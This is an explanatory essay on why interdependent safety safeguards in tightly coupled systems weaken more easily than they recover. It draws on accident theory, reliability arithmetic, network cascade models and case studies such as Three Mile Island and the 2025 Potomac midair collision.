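# Why interdependent safeguards in tightly coupled systems weaken quickly and strengthen slowly

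## Safeguards, dependence and tight coupling

A safeguard is any device, rule, check or person whose job is to prevent or limit harm, such as a smoke alarm or a pharmacist who double-checks prescriptions. Aircraft, nuclear reactors, banks and AI products all have many safeguards, and most of them share power supplies, sensors, budgets, staff or assumptions with others. Several lines of research, much of it prompted by the industrial accidents of the 1970s and 1980s, suggest that such interdependent safeguards are easier to weaken than to strengthen, though nobody has established this as a general law. Testing the claim requires a few terms from engineering and sociology, which are easier to understand when applied to a real accident.

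### How safeguards lean on one another

Safeguards are interdependent when one can't work without another, or when several rely on the same thing. A house with an electric burglar alarm and electric yard lights has two protections against thieves, but a power cut disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A safeguard is stronger the less likely it is to fail when someone needs it.

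Defence in depth is the use of several successive layers of protection, so that no single failure causes the harm. A parent practises it by buying tablets in a child-resistant bottle, putting the bottle on a high shelf and locking the cupboard. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition given by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors: "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". The protection depends heavily on the layers being independent.

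Ee and colleagues also describe a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 23 January 1961. It released two nuclear bombs, and one of them began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and a single low-voltage switch held. Ee and colleagues take the accident to show the hazard of relying on one layer of safety, or even a handful. The accident supports another reading at least as well. Three of the four mechanisms worked only while the bomb sat in an intact aircraft, so a single event could defeat all three, and adding more mechanisms of the same sort might not have helped much.

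In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure quickly reaches the next because there is little slack, time or substitute to stop it. If a traveller has three flights with forty minutes between each, a delay to the first can make them miss the other two. A night in a hotel between flights would loosen the coupling. Interactive complexity is the presence of many connections that operators cannot see or foresee. In an old house, for example, switching on the kettle may cut off the internet because both run off one extension lead behind a wardrobe.

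### Perrow's normal accidents

Both of these last terms come from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. Engineers usually respond to danger by adding warnings and safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that this remedy fails in some systems because the additions bring complexity, which creates new categories of accident. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia article, lays out the reasoning. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so any part will sometimes fail. Designers know this and put in backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated, defeating the safeguards and mystifying the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has understood it. Perrow calls such an event a system accident, or a "normal" one, because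 it is inherent in the system, though he expects it to be rare.

His chart sorts systems along the two dimensions. In a "linear" system, his term for the opposite of a complex one, the parts affect one another in a visible, expected order.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

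When part of a dam gives way, people can understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Only the top right cell of Perrow's chart combines failures that people cannot understand with failures that they cannot stop. Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement rather than measurement, and a system's position can change. He notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

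Perrow also found a management problem in complex, tightly coupled systems for which he had no clear solution. Managers at the centre, who can see the whole plant, should make the decisions when processes are fast and invariant, but the operators closest to small, puzzling failures should decide how to handle them. An organisation can hardly do both at once. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, cut them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

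### Three Mile Island, 1979

Perrow built the theory on an accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main feedwater pumps stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. These pumps supply the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have, but a core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling.

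Emergency feedwater pumps started. The valves on both of their lines were closed, in violation of the plant's licence, so no water reached the steam generators. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator checked that the pumps were running but missed both lights. According to the President's Commission, a maintenance tag hung over one light; nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the staff found the closed valves and opened them.

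Meanwhile, pressure had risen in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve had opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. An indicator light in the control room showed the valve as closed because the light tracked the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument measured the water level around the core, since the vessel was always full during normal operation. The staff relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure, and that level was high.

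Emergency cooling water was by now flowing into the circuit and might fill the pressurizer completely. The operators had been trained to avoid this, so they cut the flow. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core was no longer covered by water, and it overheated and partly melted. Perrow says over half of it melted, and credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. Very little radiation escaped. According to the NRC, the roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

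The case shows how one safeguard can undo another. The emergency cooling was working, but the operators, themselves a safeguard, turned it down because the instruments they depended on gave misleading readings. Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have easily handled any one of them if it had happened alone.

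Still, Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of a normal accident. Perrow describes the purest kind as one in which nobody has done anything seriously wrong. The President's Commission found many control room instruments out of calibration and no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Perrow concedes that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argues that one would have happened eventually even if it had. He may be right, but one accident at a badly kept plant is not enough evidence to tell. He later reviewed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and judged that none was a system accident because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in every one. The theory therefore applies to fewer disasters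 than its fame suggests, and any account of how safeguards weaken has to cover neglect as well as surprising interactions.

The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions and reject his pessimism. He treats redundancy, meaning extra backups, as if it were the only way to make a system safer. They agree that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an additional safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also swap a hazardous material for a harmless one, remove needless connections or put slack between the parts, and such changes often make a system simpler. This is an important correction. It means that strengthening need not consist of adding layers,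 and that the difficulty Perrow describes may be a difficulty with one method. (Researchers who study organisations with unusually few accidents have a different reply to him, about training and culture.)

### The Swiss cheese model

Reactor engineers thought of safeguards as layers long before Perrow's work, and the British psychologist James Reason turned those layers into the best-known diagram in safety research. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. An Australian air safety investigator later contributed the comparison to Swiss cheese.

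Writing for doctors in *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes representing its weaknesses. The holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hazard reaches a victim only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

In Reason's account, holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as making a slip or breaking a rule, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, result from decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. At Three Mile Island, the operator who missed two lights committed an active failure, while the lack of a water-level instrument was a latent condition dating from the plant's design.

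The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes it among older models that treat failure as random. The objection matters in practice because one budget cut can weaken maintenance, training and inspection in the same year, making holes in the same place in every slice. If the holes moved at random, an accident would be bad luck and another slice would nearly always help.

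Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by citing his less famous diagrams. In one from 1993, an arrow runs directly from management decisions to the barriers. Even his 2000 text traces many holes to decisions at the top. Reason knew that weaknesses share causes, but his famous picture leaves this out, so the objection applies to the picture and only partly to the theory. He also conceded that no experiment could refute the model, and said he had never meant it to be scientific at that level. The model is a good way to explain an accident to hospital staff, but it gives little help in predicting whether one more layer will do any good.

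### Drift

Researchers turned to the idea of drift to explain why the holes in the Swiss cheese model grow, which the model itself does not explain. Drift is the gradual acceptance of smaller safety margins because nothing bad has happened yet.

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen started from how people adapt at work. Almost any job leaves some freedom in how to do it, and people use that freedom to cope with circumstances, usually with good results but occasionally with bad ones. Larouzee and Le Coze credit this line of thought with inspiring the later metaphor of drift. In Rasmussen's account, managers try to reduce costs and workers try to reduce effort. Both pressures move the work closer to a limit of safe operation that no one can see clearly, without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Even at nuclear plants, researchers have repeatedly found staff modifying written instructions, and the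 changes usually look reasonable given the workload and the time available.

The best-known account of drift is sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Kroll and colleagues stress that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but social, economic and political conditions kept that knowledge from having an effect.

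Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme as a whole had more than 3,000 waivers, each permitting flight with a potential problem not fully resolved. By comparison, the shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, though some of these had a backup. Some of the waivers must reflect honest engineering judgement because, as they point out, no one can launch anything so complex if every uncertainty must be resolved first. The others may reflect extensive drift, but the total does not show how many waivers belong to each group.

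At Three Mile Island, procedures required the staff to close a second valve, behind the relief valve, whenever the outlet pipe went above 130°F. The President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above that limit before the accident and that the second valve had stayed open. The tolerated leak also accustomed operators to a hot pipe, so they could learn very little from a high temperature there, which was one of the few signs that the relief valve had stuck open.

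A general weakness of this sort of evidence is that investigators find drift by looking backwards from a disaster. Perrow complains that when they find conditions A and B at the site of an accident, they blame A and B, but no one visits the plants that had both and kept running without trouble. It is therefore mostly unknown how often margins shrink without an accident.

### Three separate claims

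The idea that interdependent safeguards weaken more easily than they strengthen combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. No standard law in safety engineering, sociology or economics states it.

One claim is that weakening a safeguard reduces safety more than improving one increases it. Two examples fit this well: the misleading light at Three Mile Island, which led the operators to cut back a working cooling system, and the zirconium at Fermi, which was meant as an improvement but made the reactor less safe. Perrow's count of four failures at Three Mile Island suggests otherwise. If the accident required all four, repairing any one might have prevented it, so a single repair would have increased safety as much as a single fault reduced it. Which case is typical depends on how the safeguards are connected, and working that out requires some probability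 theory.

A fair test of whether safeguards weaken faster than they strengthen compares similar changes, such as turning a switch off and on, or slowly losing a skill and slowly learning it. The choice of examples can easily skew the result. At Three Mile Island, the operators needed only moments to cut the emergency cooling, whereas afterwards the industry and the NRC had to revamp operator training, improve instruments, expand a programme of resident inspectors and set up a new body through which the industry polices itself. But opening the closed feedwater valves was also quick once someone had noticed them, and safeguards can weaken gradually over years.

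The last claim is that weakening stays hidden until someone needs the safeguard. A closed valve that blocks a standby pump has no effect on normal operation. Luck hides weakness too. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind and an unwarned population close by, had been absent each time. He also describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident and "an accident waiting" to happen shortly after it, though he tells the story partly as a warning about hindsight. Reason, by contrast, describes latent conditions as weaknesses that people can find and repair in advance. At Three Mile Island, two lights showed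 that the valves were closed, and a tag covered only one of them. Only weaknesses that nobody could have seen support the strong form of the claim, and they need different remedies from weaknesses that nobody looked for.

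## Models of dependent safeguards

The two simplest ways to connect safeguards are as backups, where harm happens only if every safeguard fails, and as a chain, where harm happens if any one fails. Most real systems mix the two, but the arithmetic for each is short enough to do in full.

### Backups and shared causes

Suppose a system has three independent layers and each fails 1 time in 100. All three fail together 1 time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If someone switches one layer off, the other two fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If someone instead makes one layer fail a tenth as often, the joint rate falls only by a factor of 10, to 1 in 10 million.

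These figures assume that the layers have nothing in common. The simplest way to drop that assumption is the beta-factor model. Beta, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines it, is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, such as vibration, miscalibration or poor maintenance. The rest comes from faults peculiar to that component. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* spells out a further assumption: when the common cause strikes, every component in the group fails. (The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, which disabled most of the plant's backup generators at once, came close to this.)

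If beta is 5%, each layer still fails 1% of the time, but that 1% now consists of a 0.05% chance of a failure shared by all three layers and a 0.95% chance of a separate failure. The chance that all three fail is about 0.0005 + 0.0095³, or roughly 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than if the layers failed independently.

| What changes | Three independent layers | Three layers, 5% of failures shared |
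|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,997 |
| One layer's own faults become ten times rarer | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Someone switches one layer off | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,694 |
| The shared cause becomes half as common | Does not apply | 1 in 3,986 |

With a shared cause, improving one layer or adding a fourth of the same kind barely reduces the risk. But because each layer adds little protection, switching one off raises the risk by only 18%, instead of multiplying it by 100 as it did when the layers were independent. Almost all the risk in the model now comes from the shared cause, so halving or doubling that cause roughly halves or doubles the risk. Dependence alone therefore doesn't make safeguards easier to weaken than to strengthen, but it does mean that an organisation can spend a great deal on individual layers and barely reduce the risk.

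Five per cent is an illustrative figure. American reactor analysts mostly use related but more flexible models, which estimate separately how often a failure disables two components, three, and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that, for one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps together. The figure is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature. For a pair of pumps, 1.1% of events corresponds to about 2% of each pump's failures. With a beta of 2%, the joint failure rate in the three-layer example is still about 1 in 5,000, or 200 times the independent rate.

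Shared causes of failure can also become rarer. Ma and colleagues count an average of 32.8 common-cause events a year at US nuclear plants in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The counts don't separate better design from better maintenance, and part of the drop may reflect fewer failures of every kind. Still, the tenfold drop suggests that dependent safeguards can improve, though it took about twenty years.

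Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a small defect in a widely used AI model can spread to every product built on it, so safety failures in those products may be correlated.

The beta-factor model treats failures as random, but attacks are deliberate. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so one highly secure layer may be better. In the model's terms, the attacker's skill is a shared cause of failure with a beta close to 100%. One commenter objected that safety engineers add barriers because no barrier is perfect, and don't treat having several as a reason to accept weaker ones. OscarD replied that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many cheaper ones, which seems right.

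### When every safeguard has to work

A vaccine that must stay cold from the factory to the clinic depends on a chain. Suppose it passes through five stages, each of which keeps it cold 99% of the time. All five succeed 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time, so 4.9% of the doses spoil. Making one stage perfect reduces the losses to 3.9%. Halving one stage's reliability, from 99% to 49.5%, raises them to 52%. (Researchers have measured similar weakest-link effects in AI tools.)

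The comparison isn't fair, because perfecting a stage raises its reliability by 1 percentage point, while halving its reliability lowers it by 49.5. Each point gained or lost at one stage moves the final result by about 0.96 of a point. With backups, too, equal gains and losses have equal effects. As long as safeguards fail independently and the others stay the same, the system's failure rate changes linearly with the failure rate of any one of them.

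Equal proportional changes to a backup layer also have symmetric effects, since making one layer ten times worse or better changes the whole system by the same factor. The effects are asymmetric when measured in numbers of accidents. Over 10 million emergencies, the original three layers let 10 accidents through. A tenfold deterioration in one layer adds 90 accidents, whereas a tenfold improvement prevents 9. Whether there is an asymmetry therefore depends partly on the measure, and anyone who claims one should say which measure they are using.

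The remaining asymmetry is mostly due to how much room a safeguard has to improve or get worse. A safeguard that works 99% of the time can get 99 points worse but only 1 point better. The asymmetry is reversed for a safeguard that works 10% of the time, which can get 90 points better but only 10 points worse. The claim that safeguards weaken more easily than they strengthen is therefore most plausible for safeguards that are already good.

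Cost also matters, because each further improvement to a good layer usually costs more than the last, while neglecting the layer saves money. But this depends on budgets and engineering, so it has to be checked case by case.

### Proving that a safeguard works

It takes tests to distinguish a safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 from one that fails 1 time in 10,000. A short calculation called the rule of three gives the number of tests needed.

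A safeguard that fails each trial with probability *p* passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials without a failure that a safeguard with failure rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* of about 3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 trials, which would take 82 years at one a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

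Disabling the same safeguard takes one act. This contrast is probably the best mathematical support for the asymmetry, but it compares proving that a safeguard works with switching one off. Re-enabling the safeguard also takes one act, and if nothing else has changed, the old test results still count. New or altered safeguards are the ones that need more testing. Some weakening is also easy to detect, since one test will expose a layer that someone has switched off completely. A rise in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is much harder to catch, because even at the higher rate a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

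Shared causes make the problem worse. Testing three layers separately measures how often each one fails, but not how often they fail together. Showing directly that the joint rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million trials of the whole system. Engineers usually multiply the separate rates instead and add an estimate for shared causes, which depends on data from past failures. As the plants improve, there are fewer such failures to provide that data. Ma and colleagues name the falling number of common-cause events as one of the biggest challenges for future estimates.

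### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them, and each station or computer also depends on its neighbours. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models such systems as two networks of equal size. Random links connect the nodes within each network, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's core, the one large cluster of connected nodes.

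The researchers then remove some nodes from the first network, which causes their partners in the second network to fail. These failures cut other nodes in the second network off from its core, so those nodes fail too, along with their partners in the first network. The process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

A single random network can survive the random loss of more nodes than two coupled networks can. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by some of the same researchers, gives the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial damage to prevent collapse. The threshold is 1/*k* for a single network and 2.4554/*k* for two coupled networks, where *k* is the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, a single network keeps a core if more than 25% of its nodes survive, while the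 coupled pair needs more than 61%.

The manner of collapse also differs. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *P* the share that ends up in the working core. A node has no link to the core with probability e^(−*kP*). For a single network this gives

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

In the coupled pair, a node needs a connection to the core in both networks, so the last factor appears twice:

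*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

When *P* is tiny, the right-hand side of the single-network equation is about *pkP*. A tiny core can sustain itself if *pk* is just above 1, so the core shrinks gradually to nothing as damage increases. In the coupled equation, the right-hand side is about *pk*²*P*², which is far smaller than *P*. A tiny core can't sustain itself, so the core must be either large or absent. Just above the threshold, a core with four links per node still contains about 31% of all the nodes, and slightly more damage destroys it.

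In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, just below the threshold, the cascade almost stalls for many steps before suddenly finishing in collapse. During the stall, the system would look damaged but stable.

Loosening the dependence prevents abrupt collapse. Havlin and colleagues describe simulations in which the system collapses abruptly when 80% of the nodes depend on a partner, but declines gradually, like a single network, when only 10% do. Giving some of the computers their own emergency power would have this effect, and is an example of the looser coupling that Perrow recommended.

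It is doubtful how far these results apply to real infrastructure. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) simulated a power grid the size of Poland's, with 2,383 nodes and realistic electrical flows, coupled to a communication network that helped operators contain an outage. More coupling made the grid more fragile when a failed communication node immediately shut down the power equipment beside it, but more robust in the two versions that allowed for backup batteries and let power equipment keep running without communications. The simple model leaves out the help that connections can provide in containing a failure.

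Even the theory's standard example, the blackout that covered Italy in September 2003, is weak. Researchers often describe it as a cascade that went back and forth between the power and communication networks. According to Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, overloaded transmission lines caused the power failure, and the loss of communications then slowed the repairs. They add that, despite a decade of papers on the subject, there is still no convincing evidence of failures cascading from the power grid through other infrastructure.

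### Why recovery can need better conditions than survival

Buldyrev and colleagues' model doesn't include repair, so it can't show whether strengthening is harder than weakening. In *Spontaneous recovery in dynamical networks* (2014), Majdandzic, Podobnik and colleagues studied networks whose nodes fail and recover. A node in their model can fail by itself, and is also likely to fail when too many of its neighbours are down.

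In a simplified version with invented numbers, internal faults keep a certain share of the nodes down at any time. The strain disables a further 20% of the nodes that would otherwise work, but only when more than 30% of the whole network is down.

As internal faults grow slowly from 5%, the network stays healthy until they pass 30%. Strain then disables 20% of the remaining nodes, and the share of nodes down jumps to 30% + 20% of 70%, or 44%. Reducing internal faults to 29% doesn't restore the network, because the strain persists while more than 30% of the nodes are down. For the strain to end, internal faults have to fall to 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 30%, the network can be either healthy or failing, depending on its history. If the strain disabled 40% of the remaining nodes instead of 20%, the network would not recover even if every internal fault were removed.

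Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. It supports the asymmetry because a repair that would have prevented the failure doesn't undo it. Hysteresis also helps healthy networks, which keep working in conditions where a failed network could not restart. Majdandzic and colleagues found that random fluctuations can return a failed network to health without outside help, sometimes repeatedly.

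Laboratory experiments have produced hysteresis in physical networks. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature and current. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) describes an experiment with two superconducting networks. Once the researchers coupled them so that each could heat the other, both lost superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature, and hysteresis appeared. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) reports the same pattern for current: the networks switched to the resistive state at one value as the current rose, and switched back at another as it fell. This happens because a network with resistance produces heat, which keeps both networks from recovering. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (2026) adds that hysteresis appears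 even when the heat reaches only nearby parts and the transition is gradual.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. *Modeling Multistability and Hysteresis in Urban Congestion Spreading* (2025) used real traffic data to show that a congested road's recovery depends on the state of the roads around it. A model that includes this dependence produces traffic jams that form and clear at different thresholds.

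Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than 5 million US power outages during 2019. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time, but after large storms, repairs fell well short of that. To see whether a shortage of crews might explain the shortfall, they examined Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. More than 95% of outages over 30 km from a flooded road ended within 10 hours, but 40% of those within 5 km of one lasted longer. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere, so the flooded roads are the likelier cause.

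Their model of two networks that repair each other has a state in which neither can be fixed because each needs the other. It also predicts that restarting a broken system is harder than keeping a damaged one running. The outage data support the slower repairs but not the permanent collapse, since the power came back. Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (*Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, 2016) modelled repairs made while a cascade was still spreading. Above a critical repair rate, the cascade stopped and the whole system recovered.

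### People and maintenance

Rule-breaking can spread through an organisation in a similar way. In *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, Harris and Topaz (2026) give an example of ten people who each break a rule once a certain number of colleagues, their threshold, have done so. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person breaks the rule, the second follows, and soon all ten are breaking it. If five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, only the first five break it. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups, so a survey of average attitudes would miss the difference. The model can't support the claim that such behaviour is hard to reverse, because Harris and Topaz assume that nobody stops once they have begun.

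*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, gives a better account of slow organisational decline, which it calls the capability trap. Output depends on how many hours people work and on how capable their equipment and methods are. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. When managers want more output, they can get it most quickly by taking hours from maintenance. Output rises at once, and capability declines only later.

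A team that works 40 hours a week might spend 30 on production and 10 on maintenance, with the maintenance just offsetting a natural decline in capability of 3% a month. If the team moves its maintenance hours to production, output immediately rises by a third and stays above its original level for more than nine months. After ten months, capability has fallen by about 26% and output is slightly below its original level.

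Suppose the team returns to its old maintenance routine. Output immediately falls by another quarter, because fewer hours go into production and the equipment is still in poor condition. For the next seven months, the team produces less than it would have if it had kept neglecting maintenance. After almost two years, it has regained only half the lost capability. A manager who judges the change after three or six months will conclude that maintenance doesn't raise output.

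The numbers are invented, but it follows from the model that neglect brings gains before losses and repair does the reverse. Repenning and Sterman add that managers who see output falling often blame it on lazy workers and push them harder, which takes still more time from maintenance. They based the theory on case studies of companies, mostly about productivity and quality. It probably applies even more strongly to safeguards, because neglecting machines soon reduces a factory's output, while neglecting sprinklers may have no noticeable effect until there is a fire. A team can escape the trap if it can tolerate a temporary drop in output or work extra hours for a while.

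The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi makes a much broader claim, that growth is slow and ruin is rapid. He calls this the Seneca effect, after the Roman philosopher who remarked on it. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), Bardi, Falsini and Perissi model a society that lives on natural resources. In their simplest version, the economy uses up a nonrenewable resource, and production rises and falls symmetrically. Decline becomes faster than growth only when they add drains on the economy, such as pollution and bureaucracy.

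These models are weak evidence about safeguards. Their asymmetry comes from the added drains, and the researchers describe them as simplified playgrounds that do not represent particular societies. The decline also depends on a resource that runs out, such as oil, whereas a neglected sprinkler system can get its maintenance budget back.

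## The midair collision over the Potomac, January 2025

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest US air accident since November 2001. The jet, American Airlines flight 5342, was arriving from Wichita, Kansas. The helicopter's pilot was taking her annual flying test with night-vision goggles, and an instructor sat beside her.

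The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, spent a year on the case. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, presented the full analysis to a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (DCA is the airport's code). The crews and controllers were qualified and probably not short of sleep. The sky was clear, and neither aircraft had an engine or control failure. Nothing broke that would have caused a crash by itself, so an explanation of the collision has to show why the safeguards failed together.

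### Seven safeguards that relied on one another

Helicopters cross the airport's airspace on charted routes. Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac at no more than 200 feet and passed under the path of airplanes landing on runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it flew farther out over the river. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the routes and runs air traffic control, relied on controllers and pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart and had not designed the routes to do so. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying under the ceiling kept them clear of airplanes.

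The ceiling also depended on accurate altimeters. Permitted errors in the Black Hawk's altimeter system could total more than 100 feet, which exceeds the 75-foot gap. The crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so they thought they were under the ceiling when they were well above it. Homendy reports that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months also broke an altitude limit at some point.

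Potomac TRACON, a regional radar centre, lined up arriving airplanes and was supposed to leave enough space between them for others to take off. It handed the arrivals to the airport tower about five nautical miles out. The tower normally asked for gaps of four miles at the runway, but an FAA review found that only 60% of arrivals had them. When the gaps were too short, tower controllers asked some pilots to leave the approach to the main runway, runway 1, and circle to runway 33. The radar centre could therefore rely on the tower to make up for short gaps, but the tower did this by sending airplanes across the helicopter route.

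The tower had separate positions for controlling airplanes and helicopters. Under its rules, the two were normally supposed to stay separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but a supervisor could combine them earlier. On 29 January, one controller at a time had handled both since 3:40 p.m., although there were enough staff to split the work. One controller could manage both only if helicopter pilots kept themselves away from airplanes, because keeping every helicopter a fixed distance from them would have made the controller much busier.

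Safety also depended on someone noticing when the controller's workload became too much. The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for a second controller, but decided to carry on after a helicopter left the airspace. The supervisor, who had been supervising for over two hours, later said there had been only one helicopter at a time, although there were five about 90 seconds before the collision.

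Visual separation was supposed to keep the helicopters and airplanes apart. Controllers must normally keep a helicopter and an arriving jet at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under visual separation, a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it, and the controller can then waive any minimum distance. This depends on the controller describing the airplane well enough for the pilot to pick it out, and on the pilot actually seeing it. A former operations manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on pilots to maintain visual separation "99% of the time" because of the layout of the helicopter routes.

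Helicopters and airplanes used different radio frequencies, even when they shared a controller. Both crews could hear the controller, but neither could hear the other, so each depended on him to pass on what it needed to know. If two people spoke at once on the same frequency, one transmission could block the other, and no device alerted the controller.

The tower's conflict alert sounds and flashes when radar suggests that two aircraft may collide. It looks and sounds the same whether the danger is remote or immediate, so the controller has to judge the urgency. In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. According to research that Homendy cites, 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and frequent false alarms can dull controllers' reactions to real ones.

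The jet's last safeguard was its onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which works in two stages. A traffic advisory announces "Traffic, traffic", and pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend, which they must do even if a controller has told them otherwise. During a descent, TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground, so preventing a collision then depends on controllers and pilots' eyesight. Its designers chose that limit partly to avoid unnecessary commands during routine flying, including when pilots are using visual separation.

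Most of these protections depended, directly or indirectly, on a helicopter pilot seeing the right airplane in the dark. Because that one error could undermine most of them, counting them as seven separate safeguards would greatly overstate how safe the airspace was.

### Years of thinner margins

Controllers and pilots came to rely on visual separation because it kept traffic moving. Applying the standard distances would have required controllers to hold helicopters and sometimes to send airliners around for another attempt at landing. An Army instructor told the NTSB that he had sometimes reported seeing distant traffic before he actually saw it, because he knew it was no threat and might otherwise have to hold. "I can't be the only one," he said. In November 2024, FAA inspectors heard tower controllers tell arriving airliners that nearby helicopters had them in sight, although the helicopter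 pilots had not yet said so.

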